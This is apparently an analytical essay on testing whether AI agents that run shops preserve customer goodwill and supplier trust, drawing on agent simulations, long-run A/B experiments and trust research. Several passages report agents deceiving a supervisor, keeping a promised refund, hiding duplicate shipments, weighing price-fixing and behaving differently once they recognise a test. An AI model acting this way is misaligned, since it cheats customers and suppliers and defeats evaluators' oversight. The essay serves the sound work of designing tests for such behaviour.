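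Each client has a trust level, which rises when the agent completes a job for that client. Higher trust opens up better-paid jobs and reduces the work that later jobs require by up to half, so the same staff can finish up to twice as many. But each completed job slightly lowers trust with every other client, so an agent that spreads its work across many clients gets little of this benefit.

About a third of the clients are traps. They offer good money, but once the agent accepts, the job grows until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. If the agent misses a deadline, the firm loses 35% of the advertised fee and some of its standing in that line of work. The agent has to work out from its own failures which clients to avoid, and it sees only the last 20 turns of its history, plus whatever it has written in a notepad.

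He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average of $1.27 million, followed by GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Seven models ended the year with less than they started with. The most successful models settled on one or two clients within about two months, and each completed job then made the next one easier. Most models stayed at trust level 1 or 2 with most clients. The researchers classified the notepads from 30 runs, and only six listed clients to favour.

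These failures lowered the agents' own scores, so they look like poor planning and record-keeping. No agent in YC-Bench has to choose between treating a client fairly and making money. The failures still matter to an owner, because a real agent can also lose a good supplier by forgetting which supplier was good.

Opus 4.6 came first in the simulation where trust raised its score within the year. In Vending-Bench, where trust apparently had no effect on the score, it promised a customer $3.50 and kept the money. An agent that looked after relationships only when doing so raised its score would behave this way. The two simulations differ in too many other ways to establish that explanation, but an owner could test it by changing only how trust affects later income.

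YC-Bench has two features that an owner would not want to copy. It scores only final funds, so trust left over at the end of the year is worth nothing. It also rewards relying on one or two clients, which would considerably reduce a real business's option value.

*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks trust separately from results. One AI agent, the performer, works through 14 connected consulting tasks for a start-up, and another, the supervisor, reviews each attempt. After each review, the supervisor updates three scores: its trust in the performer, its satisfaction with the work and its comfort in the relationship. Each score starts at 0 and can range from −1 to 1. A task is complete when satisfaction reaches a set threshold. If the performer runs out of attempts first, the pair move on to the next task anyway.

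Random events put the performer under pressure. For example, part of a survey or, in the most severe version, all of the original research may go missing, which makes inventing data more tempting. After the last task, a separate auditor reads the whole record and marks where the performer deceived the supervisor.

Across 11 models, Xu and colleagues found that deception varied by model and rose with pressure. Deception went together with falling trust, even where the work still looked good. Because satisfaction alone decides whether a task is complete, a performer can finish task after task while trust declines, much as the refund agent can report good quarters while goodwill declines. Some models that had seemed honest in short tests deceived the supervisor here, often in a chain where one misstatement led to the next. The auditor could see such a chain only by reading the record from beginning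 to end.

The supervisor can mark the performer down only for what it notices, so a successful lie leaves trust unchanged or even raises it. Wells Fargo similarly kept its good reputation for years while its employees were opening false accounts. A tester therefore needs the auditor's list of lies as well as the supervisor's trust score. Because the supervisor is a language model, its score is at best a rough guide to how a human manager or customer would react.

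### Real shops that gave too much away

An agent can also be too generous. In Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs started in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, and the shop lost money partly because the agent gave too much away. By August, agents were running seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses, with sales of more than $14,000, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Customers send the agents requests over Slack, so anyone in the office can ask for a discount.

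Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested an AI agent in December 2025 by having it run a kiosk in their offices with $1,000 to start, while a second agent acted as its chief executive. The business ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the journalists had persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock.

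That agent would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only refused refunds. Its giveaways can't have built much goodwill either, since the reporters were trying to break the machine and did not plan to become regular customers. A useful test has to include people who ask for things they are not owed and record what the agent gives them.

The 2025 agents look too soft, and several of the 2026 agents look too hard. The setting may explain part of the difference. The 2025 agents faced colleagues and reporters who kept arguing, while the 2026 agents received emails from simulated strangers and had instructions to maximise a bank balance.

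### Whether a model that recognises a simulation tells us anything

Many of these models worked out that they were in a simulation, and some acted on it. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". An owner might find this reassuring, because a deployed agent will have real customers.

But a model's awareness that it is in a simulation can also improve its conduct. Opus 4.8 turned down one price-fixing scheme because it was "probably against the rules", and it sometimes considered what punishments the simulation might include. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had turned down collusion on the grounds that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. If fear of the simulation's rules restrained Opus 4.8, it may not show the same restraint in a shop without them. The test alone therefore doesn't show whether the model would behave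 better or worse in deployment.

Testing is likely to get harder. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, does not think this is a reason to dismiss the results. According to Inc. Russia, Petersson argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, and that nobody has shown that current models can. This argument is especially strong for customer service, because a refund agent sees an email and an order number both at work and in a simulation. An agent that can conclude a simulated customer isn't real can therefore conclude the same about a real customer.

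If an agent behaves badly in a simulation, that is a good reason to keep it from handling refunds until somebody has explained the behavior. Good behavior deserves less weight, because the model may have recognized the test and behaved well for that reason.

### A test with customers who remember

For the shop with the refund agent, an owner could build a narrower simulation than Vending-Bench, covering only the refund desk and later sales:

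1. Give every simulated customer a purchase history and a chance of buying again. The chance drops when the agent refuses a valid refund and recovers slowly, and some customers tell others.
2. Mix in claims that are invalid under the shop's terms.
3. Let the drop in sales begin a quarter after the refusal, with nothing in the agent's reports to connect the two.
4. Run everything twice, with the same emails and the same random events. In one version refusals reduce later sales, and in the other they have no effect.
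5. Score the agent on cash, and read the level of goodwill at the end without showing it to the agent.

If the agent refuses few valid refunds in either version, it is paying what the shop owes, and its handling of invalid claims will show whether it simply pays everyone. If it refuses many only in the version where refusals are harmless, it protects goodwill for the sake of the return, and will probably stop when the return falls outside its score. If it refuses many in both versions, it could have missed the link between refusals and the return. The owner can check by explaining the link at the start and running the test again.

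Even an agent that understands the link may refuse refunds, because much of the loss comes after the year ends, as in the refund example. The table extends that example to other patterns of refusal, with figures in thousands of dollars. The last column subtracts the shortfall in closing goodwill, valued at its shadow price.

| When the agent refuses valid refunds | Cash for the year | Closing goodwill | Cash less lost goodwill |
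|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 400.0 | 1.000 | 400 |
| Last quarter only | 408.0 | 0.970 | 383 |
| Last three quarters | 415.3 | 0.919 | 348 |
| All year | 415.2 | 0.897 | 329 |

The honest agent ranks last on cash but first when the closing stock is counted. The tester should also look at refusals quarter by quarter, because an agent that pays until September and then stops, as in the second row, has a good average record even though it has planned around the end of the test.

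No simple formula gives the shadow price when customers gossip and forgive at different speeds. Instead, the owner can keep the simulation running after the scored year ends, with the same customers and a simple program that takes over and pays every valid refund. In the invented shop, a year of refusals gained $15,000, but the next two years would bring in about $59,000 less than they would after a year of honest service. Since the speed of recovery is a guess, the simulation is worth running with both a fast and a slow one.

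An agent's final balance is a poor way to detect whether it refuses valid refund requests. Opus 5's average balance in Vending-Bench 2 has a margin of ±$2,094, about twenty times the $108-per-game difference between its refunds and Sol's. Counting refund decisions works better. A tester needs roughly 140 valid requests per agent to distinguish one that refuses 5% of them from one that refuses 15%, assuming the decisions are independent.

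In practice the requests within a run are not independent, because agents write themselves policies. Grok 4.7, for example, wrote a standing rule in its notes to hide duplicate shipments. Once an agent has made a note to ignore refund emails, the next fifty refusals add almost no information. Twenty runs with seven valid requests each therefore give far more information than two runs with seventy. A year of Vending-Bench 2 costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, so twenty runs of each of the two versions would cost between about $4,000 and $32,000 in total. A simulation of the refund desk alone should need fewer messages and cost less. The owner will have to pay for the test again whenever the model changes.

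Running two versions also helps if the model thinks the customers are simulated. It will probably think so in both, so the difference between the versions still shows whether it responds to goodwill, even if the number of refusals in each is a poor predictor of its behavior with real customers.

To estimate how often the agent will turn down valid claims, the owner can have it draft decisions on the shop's actual refund requests for a few weeks while an employee makes the real ones. If the agent turns down 2% of valid claims in the simulation and 12% in its drafts, the owner should plan on 12%.

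## Measuring customer goodwill with long experiments and early indicators

An owner who expects the agent to turn down 12% of valid claims still doesn't know what those refusals will cost. Finding out requires real customers and usually takes many months. Online companies have the most experience with this because they can randomly divide millions of users into groups and track what each group does. They usually run A/B tests, in which one group gets the existing version of a product and another gets a changed version. The difference between the groups' behavior is the effect of the change.

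Most A/B tests last a week or two, which is enough for changes that people react to at once. Goodwill moves more slowly. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities had learned about such delays. When a social media platform changes how it ranks posts, the effect on the number of daily users has a half-life of about a month, meaning that half of the eventual effect has appeared by then. If the remainder keeps halving at that pace,

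share of the effect visible after t days = 1 − 2^(−t/30)

After seven days the share is 15%. A test that averages over the week measures only about 8%, because almost none of the effect has appeared in the first few days. After 90 days the share is 87.5%.

The invented shop responds even more slowly, because its goodwill moves only a tenth of the way to its new level each quarter. A one-quarter A/B test of refusing every valid refund would show the 8% rise in profit but not the eventual 22% fall.

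### Separating what customers learn from how they react at once

Google's search-advertising group wanted to know whether showing people more ads, or worse ones, taught them to ignore ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why it was not enough to run an ordinary A/B test for longer. A page with more ads gets more ad clicks on the first day, and this immediate effect varies with the season and with other changes to the system. People's growing reluctance to click is often much smaller than those variations. The researchers could not remove them with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment:

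1. Before the test, both groups get the same ads, which shows whether they behave alike.
2. One group then gets the changed ads, usually for about three months, while the other keeps the usual ones.
3. Afterwards both groups get the same ads again. This is the *post-period*. Any difference in clicks now comes from what the earlier ads taught people.

A shop could do the same with two styles of customer service. Suppose a curt agent serves half the customers for six months while a patient one serves the rest, and then the patient agent serves everyone. If the customers who had the curt agent keep buying less than the others, the gap measures how much less goodwill they had at the end of the six months.

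A post-period gives no result until the test is over, so the Google researchers added a second experiment to follow the change as it happened. They identified users by cookies, the small files that a website leaves in a browser. Each day they drew a new random set of cookies from a large pool that normally got the usual ads, and showed that set the changed ads for one day. They then compared this group, which was almost new to the changed ads, with the group that had been seeing them for weeks. The difference between the two groups measured how much people had learned so far.

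The researchers plotted this gap for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, willingness to click approached a new level along the exponential curve in the formula above, and a single learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. A company that knows the rate can stop a test early and scale up the result, but an error in the rate distorts the estimate much more when the test is short. After a week, the company must multiply the observed effect by 4.6 if the half-life is 20 days and by 13 if it is 60. After 90 days, the multipliers are 1.05 and 1.55.

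Their conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), concludes that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove the learning. Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The researchers describe the business impact of that cut as positive but give no revenue figures. Google depends on advertising revenue, so it probably wouldn't have made such a large cut unless it believed the evidence.

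Both designs miss effects that spread between the groups. If an annoyed customer warns a friend in the other group, both groups buy less and the difference between them shrinks. An experiment can't split a reputation or a regulator's confidence into two random groups, so measuring these assets requires other methods.

### What the long experiments found

*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month experiment at the internet radio service Pandora. From June 2014 to April 2016, nine groups of listeners heard different amounts of advertising. Pandora scheduled three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads in each. Nearly 35 million listeners took part, including a large control group. Not every slot had a buyer, so the group with the fewest scheduled ads heard 2.7 an hour and the group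 with the most heard 5.0.

By the final month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening by 2.1%. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at the start of the experiment and by 0.07% at the end. The effect levelled off only after 12 to 15 months, so a test of a month or two could have understated it by a factor of three. Over four-fifths of the loss came from people who listened on fewer days or stopped altogether. On the days people did listen, they listened for almost as long as before.

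Even the full effect was small compared with the gain in advertising. One more ad an hour was an increase of about 28%, so with listening down by 2.1%, Pandora would still have played about 25% more ads in total. If advertisers paid the same for each ad, the heavier load was probably worth it even in the long run. So a short test can miss two-thirds of the damage and still lead to the right decision. Goli and colleagues had agreed not to discuss what Pandora should do, and listeners' true response may be somewhat larger, because the experiment changed the ads only in the mobile app.

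A later Pandora experiment covered more than seven million users for 18 months. According to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, listening again took over a year to settle, while paid subscriptions settled in under six months. An experiment can therefore have to run much longer for one measure than for another, even with the same customers.

Goli and colleagues also tested what Pandora would have concluded without an experiment, by comparing listeners who happened to hear different numbers of ads. These comparisons were often badly wrong. They suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed an increase. The shop would have the same problem if it compared customers whose refunds the agent refused with those whose refunds it paid, because the two groups probably differed before they contacted the shop.

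At Pandora, the early result had the right direction but the wrong size. In some other experiments, the direction was wrong too. *Notifications* (2023) quotes a post by Meta analysts about what happened when Facebook sent some users only a few notifications. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects two cases about content quality. The table adds a Pinterest experiment from Sigerson and colleagues in which the early result was too high.

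| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends far fewer notifications | Usage falls | After a year, usage is higher than with the normal number |
| Facebook removes some quality rules from its ranking | After a month, people see about 0.4% more posts | After two years, overall activity is lower |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" videos lower | After three weeks, watch time is down 0.5% | After three months, watch time is up |
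| Pinterest adds badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |

The users for whom Facebook removed the quality rules are a *holdout group*, a random set of people whom a company keeps on a different version of its product for months or years. The Facebook and YouTube figures come from internal documents, books and a company blog, and have no margins of error, so they are poor evidence of how large reversals are, though good evidence that they happen.

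Meta has since reduced Instagram notifications as well. *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports a significantly lower daily volume and a higher click-through rate. The higher rate is weak evidence of goodwill, because dropping the notifications that people are least likely to click raises the rate automatically.

In *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism*, Anderson and Simester (2010) followed more than 50,000 customers of a retailer for 28 months to see what people do when something they have bought is later sold for less. The retailer sent some customers a catalogue with discounts averaging 62% and others one with discounts averaging 34%, according to Time. Among customers who had earlier paid full price, the deeper discounts led to 14.8% fewer orders over the 28 months. Of these customers, 34% of those sent the deeper discounts never ordered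 again, compared with 27.1% of those sent the smaller ones, the trade magazine JCK reported.

The best customers reacted most strongly. Among those who had bought most recently and at the highest prices, revenue fell by more than $90 per customer. The retailer lost about $155,000 in profit overall, or roughly $3 for every customer in the experiment, but that average obscures how unevenly customers reacted. Anderson and Simester repeated the experiment with a clothing retailer that discounted more often. This time, 110,000 customers got a sale catalogue just after Christmas, and orders dropped by 4%. Time magazine suggested that steep discounts may make goods look second-rate. The retailer loses orders under either explanation, but Anderson and Simester concluded that explanations other than annoyance did not fit.

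However, discounts do not always reduce goodwill. *Long Run Effects of Promotion Depth* reports earlier catalogue experiments by Anderson and Simester, in which deeper discounts reduced later purchases by established customers but increased them among first-time customers. Stanford GSB's *The Lingering Impact of Promotional Price Cuts* describes a supermarket experiment with a design much like Google's post-period. For five weeks some stores cut prices by 30% and others by 10%, and for the next five weeks all offered 10% off. Customers who had seen the deep cuts were 22% more likely to respond to the later offers, though some of the extra sales went to competing products. A shop that tests an end-of-quarter discount should therefore look at results for new and established customers separately before averaging them.

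### Predicting the long run from early signs

Few owners can wait 28 months for an answer. The usual shortcut is a *surrogate index*, a prediction of a long-run outcome computed from several short-run measurements. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed the method and published it in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026.

Suppose the shop's records show that customers who order again within 30 days of a complaint spend $200 over the next year, and the rest spend $80. In a one-month test, 30% of the old agent's customers order again and 28% of the new agent's do. The predicted loss is 0.02 × $120 = $2.40 per customer. A real index would use more early measurements, such as visits, complaints and the size of the next order, and weight each one using past records.

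The prediction holds only under strong assumptions, two of which Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, set out:

- *Surrogacy*: if two customers have the same early measurements, it makes no difference to their later spending which agent served them.
- *Comparability*: early and later behaviour go together in the new test just as they did in the old records.

The link between early and later use in the old records must also be causal. If people use a service often both this week and next year because they have a lot of free time, a company that increases this week's use won't necessarily increase next year's.

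Surrogacy would fail at the shop if a customer the agent had misled placed one more order to use up a voucher and then left. It would also fail if the agent kept misleading people after the test, because the first month's figures can't include harm done later. An owner deciding whether to keep an agent permanently always faces this second problem. In data from 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, Hartog and colleagues found signs that both assumptions fail. They propose predicting a new experiment's long-run effect from the effects in similar past experiments, which requires a large collection of them.

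In the most encouraging check, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results measured over 63 days. The two led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the changes Netflix would have approved using the index, 79% also passed on the 63-day measurement. Netflix would have identified only 65% of the changes worth approving, but would not have approved any that proved clearly harmful.

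The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because about 79% of the 63-day results showed no clear effect, and a rule that always predicted "no clear effect" would have been right that often. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used to predict it, which make up more than a fifth of the period. 63 days is also short compared with the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to settle. Zhang and colleagues show that Netflix can safely shorten a two-month test of its recommendation software, but not that two weeks of data would reveal a slow loss of goodwill.

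### When a short test is good enough

*Evaluating for the Long Term* reports that most of its experts thought short tests get the direction of an effect right. They considered reversals rare and over-represented in published work, because a reversal makes a better story. Microsoft, for example, reported in 2012 that it could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

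They also found it hard to improve on the simplest indicator, the early effect on the same measure the company cares about in the long run. For example, to predict whether customers will still be buying in a year, a company would look at whether they are buying now. Managers want to know why an indicator moved, and they lose confidence in a complicated index that nobody can explain. Such an index can also look more precise than it is, because its margin of error leaves out the chance that its assumptions are wrong.

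This is reassuring for a company testing a new page layout, but less so for one whose agent might spend goodwill, because the reversals the experts reported cluster in three areas: content quality or relevance, "hyper monetization" in games, and pricing. In hyper monetization, a company extracts more money from players now and loses them later. Pricing is on the list partly because guests can book a room months ahead, so a short price test catches only some of the bookings for any given night. An agent scored on quarterly profit can raise its score in roughly the same ways, by giving worse service, taking more from each customer, or changing prices. It could also refuse refunds, which is similar to hyper monetization.

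The experts' experience also comes from changes people proposed for many different reasons. An agent that tries many actions and keeps those that raise this month's profit will probably find more of the harmful exceptions, and it may learn to move the early indicator directly.

Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic evidence is scarce. Companies usually stop a test early when the result is very good or very bad, so the long experiments mostly involve milder changes. Companies also tend to release a change to all users if it looks good after two weeks, which leaves no comparison group to reveal a later reversal. Some reversals must therefore have gone unnoticed, though nobody can say how many.

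The choice of indicator matters most where revenue and customers' interest conflict. The experts warned that early revenue may be a poor guide to later revenue in those cases. The shop should therefore judge goodwill by whether customers come back, not by the agent's first-quarter profit. It also shouldn't borrow an indicator from a different kind of change, because one that worked for notifications can mislead about ranking. A few long experiments are enough to check whether an indicator works, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace long experiments.

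### Facebook users and ads

Two studies of Facebook suggest that users sometimes mind ads much less than one might expect. Since 2013 Facebook has kept a random group of users, 0.5% of the total in 2022, from seeing almost any ads. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) offered 53,166 people money to give up Facebook for a month. Some were from this group and others were ordinary users, and some of the offers were real. The typical person without ads wanted $31.95 and the typical person with ads wanted $31.04, a difference well within the margin of error. The study was large enough to detect a difference of about $3.18 in most cases.

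Users who saw ads did spend 9.4% less time on Facebook than those who didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that time is a poor measure of what users get from the site, since an ad may send them somewhere else. But the survey reached only people who had used Facebook in the past month, so it missed anyone the ads had already driven away. Five of the seven authors worked for Meta during the research.

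Working independently of Facebook, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American users who installed a browser extension. The extension hid 82% of the ads for some users, who spent only 6% more time on the site over six weeks. The effect was no larger after nineteen weeks. For others, the extension replaced their ads with ads meant for somebody else, and their active time fell by 13% in the long run. This fits Google's finding that people respond to ad quality, and suggests that quality can matter more than quantity.

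The Facebook results are consistent with Pandora's. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that 1% more ads reduces use by less than 0.1%, and Pandora's long-run figure was 0.07%. Slow learning cannot explain the small effect in Facebook's holdout group, because its members had gone without ads since they joined. People seem to accept ads in exchange for a free service. The studies therefore give an owner reason not to assume that every annoyance uses up a lot of goodwill, but none of them tested what happens when a company breaks a promise.

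### What a small firm can do

A firm with a few thousand customers has a harder time, because goodwill shows up as small differences in whether people come back. If a share p of customers stays under the old arrangement and a share q under the new one, then

customers needed per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If 80% of customers normally stay for the year, the numbers are:

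| Retention falls from 80% to | Customers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 79% | 25,600 |
| 78% | 6,500 |
| 75% | 1,100 |
| 70% | 290 |

A small test that finds no significant difference can still miss a loss several times the agent's gain. In the invented shop, the agent's gain of $8,000 a quarter would cover a loss of about 1% of goodwill. If retention moves in proportion to goodwill, it would fall from 80% to about 79.2%. But with 1,100 customers per group, the shop can reliably detect only a fall to 75%, which would cost about $52,000. The owner should ask how large a loss is still consistent with the data, and whether the business could withstand it.

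A longer experiment needs fewer customers when the damage accumulates. Suppose a curt agent reduces goodwill as fast as the refusals did. After one quarter, retention would be 77.6%, and the shop would need about 4,500 customers per group to detect the difference. After a year, retention would be 71.8%, and 420 customers per group would be enough.

It also helps to count only the customers the agent could have affected. Suppose 5% of customers contact the refund desk in a year, and the agent's manner lowers their retention from 80% to 60%. Retention across all customers then falls by one percentage point, which takes 25,600 people per group to detect. Among those who contacted the desk, it falls by twenty points, and about 80 people per group are enough, which the shop would get from about 1,600 customers per group. The shop must assign customers to an agent before they contact the desk,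 and the comparison will miss any effect on their friends.

The owner can randomly vary things that the shop is free to give or withhold, such as how soon a person takes over from the agent, or whether customers get an apology voucher when a parcel is late. The owner shouldn't refuse valid refunds at random to measure the harm, because the shop owes customers that money.

The most practical way to measure the effect of the agent as a whole is a holdout, in which the shop assigns a random tenth of its customers to human staff for at least a year and never switches anyone between the groups. With 20,000 customers, it could detect a fall in retention of a little over 2.5 percentage points. If the agent's model changes during the year, the comparison will show the combined effect of all the versions but not the effect of each one. The owner can also record how many people in each group buy again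 within 90 days, and check at the end of the year whether the groups differed in the same direction on that early figure as on retention.

Customers may stay because leaving is hard, so retention can overstate goodwill however large the sample is. A customer with eight months left on a contract, or a large balance of loyalty points, counts as retained however angry they are. At Pandora, more ads led more listeners to pay $4.99 a month for the ad-free version, so the more irritating service looked better by subscriber count alone. An agent that made it harder to cancel would raise retention while using up goodwill. The owner can measure goodwill better among customers who are free to leave, such as those whose contract has just ended or who have spent their last points. If 80% of all customers stay but only 60% of those whose contracts have just ended do, the 60% is the better guide to goodwill.

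## Measuring reputation, relationships and institutional trust

A shop with 20,000 customers can assign a random tenth of them to human staff as a control group. The same shop may have only twelve suppliers, one regulator and one reputation, which it can't split into groups. The owner has to judge these relationships by how the other party behaves, and compare that behaviour with something other than a control group.

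The table lists what an owner can usually see. The entries are judgements about an ordinary firm.

| Whose trust | What the owner can read | How late it comes | What else could explain a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Time taken to answer a request for a quote; deposits and payment terms; who gets stock in a shortage | Replies within weeks, terms at the next renewal, stock at the next shortage | The supplier is short of cash or staff |
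| Partners, such as a courier or an online marketplace | Audits requested, clauses added to the contract, renewal | Often a year or more | A new policy for everybody |
| Staff | How often they redo the agent's work; complaints; resignations; survey answers | Weeks for redone work, months for resignations | A bad manager, or better jobs elsewhere |
| Regulators | Requests for information, inspections, conditions on a licence | Months or years, and often only after something has come to light | A campaign against the whole industry |
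| A professional community | Share of contributions accepted, time to a reply, new rules for outsiders | Weeks for replies, months for rules | Too few people to answer |
| The public | Reviews, complaints, press coverage, survey answers | Days for reviews, years for a scandal | News about a competitor |

Damage to a business relationship usually shows up in small ways before it becomes expensive. A supplier who takes three days to answer instead of one has cost the shop almost nothing so far, but may send its stock to somebody else in the next shortage. The owner can work out past reply times and payment terms from old emails and invoices, but can't reconstruct what the staff thought last spring, so the first staff survey has to come before the agent starts work.

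Survey respondents may also hide their dissatisfaction from a business they depend on. A supplier that makes a third of its sales to a shop is unlikely to say on the shop's questionnaire that it is fed up. Actions the supplier takes at its own expense are better evidence of how it sees the shop.

### Trust as checking saved

One such expense is checking. A party that trusts another verifies less of what it is told, so the verification it skips gives a measure of trust:

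value of trust = cost of the checks a stranger would face − cost of the checks this party faces

Suppose a supplier lets a shop pay 30 days after delivery and takes its word about faulty goods, while new buyers have to pay on delivery and send faulty goods back for inspection. The shop buys $40,000 of goods a month, so at 2% interest a quarter the credit saves it $800 a quarter. It also reports 50 faulty items a quarter, and not having to return them saves $12 each, or another $600. The supplier's trust is therefore worth $1,400 a quarter to the shop, before counting what the supplier saves on inspections. If the supplier starts asking for half of the faulty items back, the shop loses only $300 a quarter, but the request is a sign that the supplier trusts it less.

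The terms a supplier offers a stranger serve as a control group. Without them, the shop's owner can't tell whether the supplier distrusts the shop or checks everybody.

Less checking can also be a bad sign. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models trust between the users and developers of AI systems as reduced monitoring. Suppose a developer earns 10 per round from a user, safety costs it 2, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 1. If the user never checks, the developer earns 8 a round by being safe and 9 by being unsafe. If the user checks every round and leaves after the first unsafe one, then over ten rounds the developer still earns 8 a round by being safe but averages only 0.9 by being unsafe. When both sides in the model could copy whatever paid best, safe and widely used products became the lasting outcome only if penalties exceeded the cost of safety and users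 could afford to check at least occasionally.

An agent can profit most by deceiving a supplier who has stopped checking, so the owner needs to read a sample of the agent's messages as well as the supplier's terms.

### Measuring trust between AI agents

In June 2026, Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, used skipped checks to measure how far AI agents trust one another. Four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each knows the answer to one arithmetic puzzle. For the other three, it can see who has endorsed an answer but not what the answer is. In each round, an agent can do one of three things:

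- pass
- pay one of its four coins to see a puzzle and solve it for itself
- volunteer a complete password

A correct password frees everyone still alive, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Those who escape keep their unspent coins as their score.

Three of the agents are copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script, so Chen controls when it is wrong. The others never see D make a mistake and have to infer that it did from a conflicting answer or a volunteer's death.

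Some models check often, no matter who they play with. Chen therefore first ran each model with no memory of earlier games, to measure how it treats strangers. Chen then ran it with memory and a D that was always right. In a third version, D got the first game wrong and the next ten right. The table gives the average number of checks per game, and its last column covers the ten games after D's mistake.

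| Model | No memory | D always right | Reduction | After one early error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 85% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 76% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 73% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 58% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 41% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 8% | 5.2 |

Chen found that the four more capable models cut their checking of a proven team by roughly 60–85%. They made this cut within a few games with a reliable partner, but trust came back more slowly after a failure, and most models had not returned to their lowest level of checking by the eleventh game. Sonnet doesn't fit this pattern well, since on average it checked no more after an early error than without one.

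The timing of errors mattered more than their number. When D made two mistakes in a row, Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at D's puzzle. When the same two mistakes came several games apart, the share was 24%, even though the second mistake was more recent. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. If suppliers react the same way, an agent that sends ten wrong orders in one week will do more damage than one that sends ten over a year.

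Suspicion also spread to teammates who had done nothing wrong. After D's early error, about half of Opus's extra checks went to the other two copies' puzzles. GPT-5.1 concentrated on D instead, raising D's share of its checks from 7% to 48%. Similarly, a supplier misled by a shop's agent could start double-checking the shop's human buyers too.

Chen ran each model only five times with the reliable partner and ten times with each pattern of errors, on simple sums and with a scripted D. The percentages are weak evidence of how a human wholesaler behaves. The method is more useful, because a firm can compare the checks it faces with those a newcomer faces. The results may also apply directly to shops whose suppliers use AI agents to answer their email.

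### How fast a reputation falls

Buyers on eBay rate sellers in public, which makes reputation unusually easy to measure. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) traced sellers' histories there in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*. A seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. If each rate held for four weeks, the seller's weekly sales would end up about 41% lower than without the bad rating.

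Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less harm. A buyer learns more from the first negative rating on a clean record than from the fifth on a poor one. A seller whose record is already poor has less to protect, which may be one reason the next negative rating comes sooner. For a business owner, the shadow price of a reputation therefore depends on its condition, and if the business has a clean record, the first lie an agent tells may do the most harm.

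Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some may have been exploiting a reputation they no longer needed, like the refund agent in its last three quarters. Others may have been serving customers badly because they were going out of business. We can't distinguish these explanations from the ratings alone, or work out how much of the fall in sales the rating itself caused, since whatever annoyed the first unhappy buyer may have annoyed others who left no rating.

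Paul Slovic proposed that trust in general is easier to destroy than to create. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), he found that bad news about nuclear power lowered people's stated trust much more than good news raised it. His suggested reasons include that people find reports of bad events more believable and that bad events are more visible. Newspapers can report an accident, but they have no event to report when a plant runs safely for another year.

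Later researchers narrowed the claim. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had the larger effect overall, but most people there already opposed such food, and those with firm views interpreted events to fit them. Bad news clearly had a larger effect independent of prior views only among the undecided. *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk perception* makes a different objection, drawing on work by Earle and colleagues that distinguishes trust based on shared values, which is resilient, from confidence that someone will meet a standard, which one failure can break. On this account, Slovic measured mostly confidence, and he chose nuclear power, a subject on which people were ready to believe the worst.

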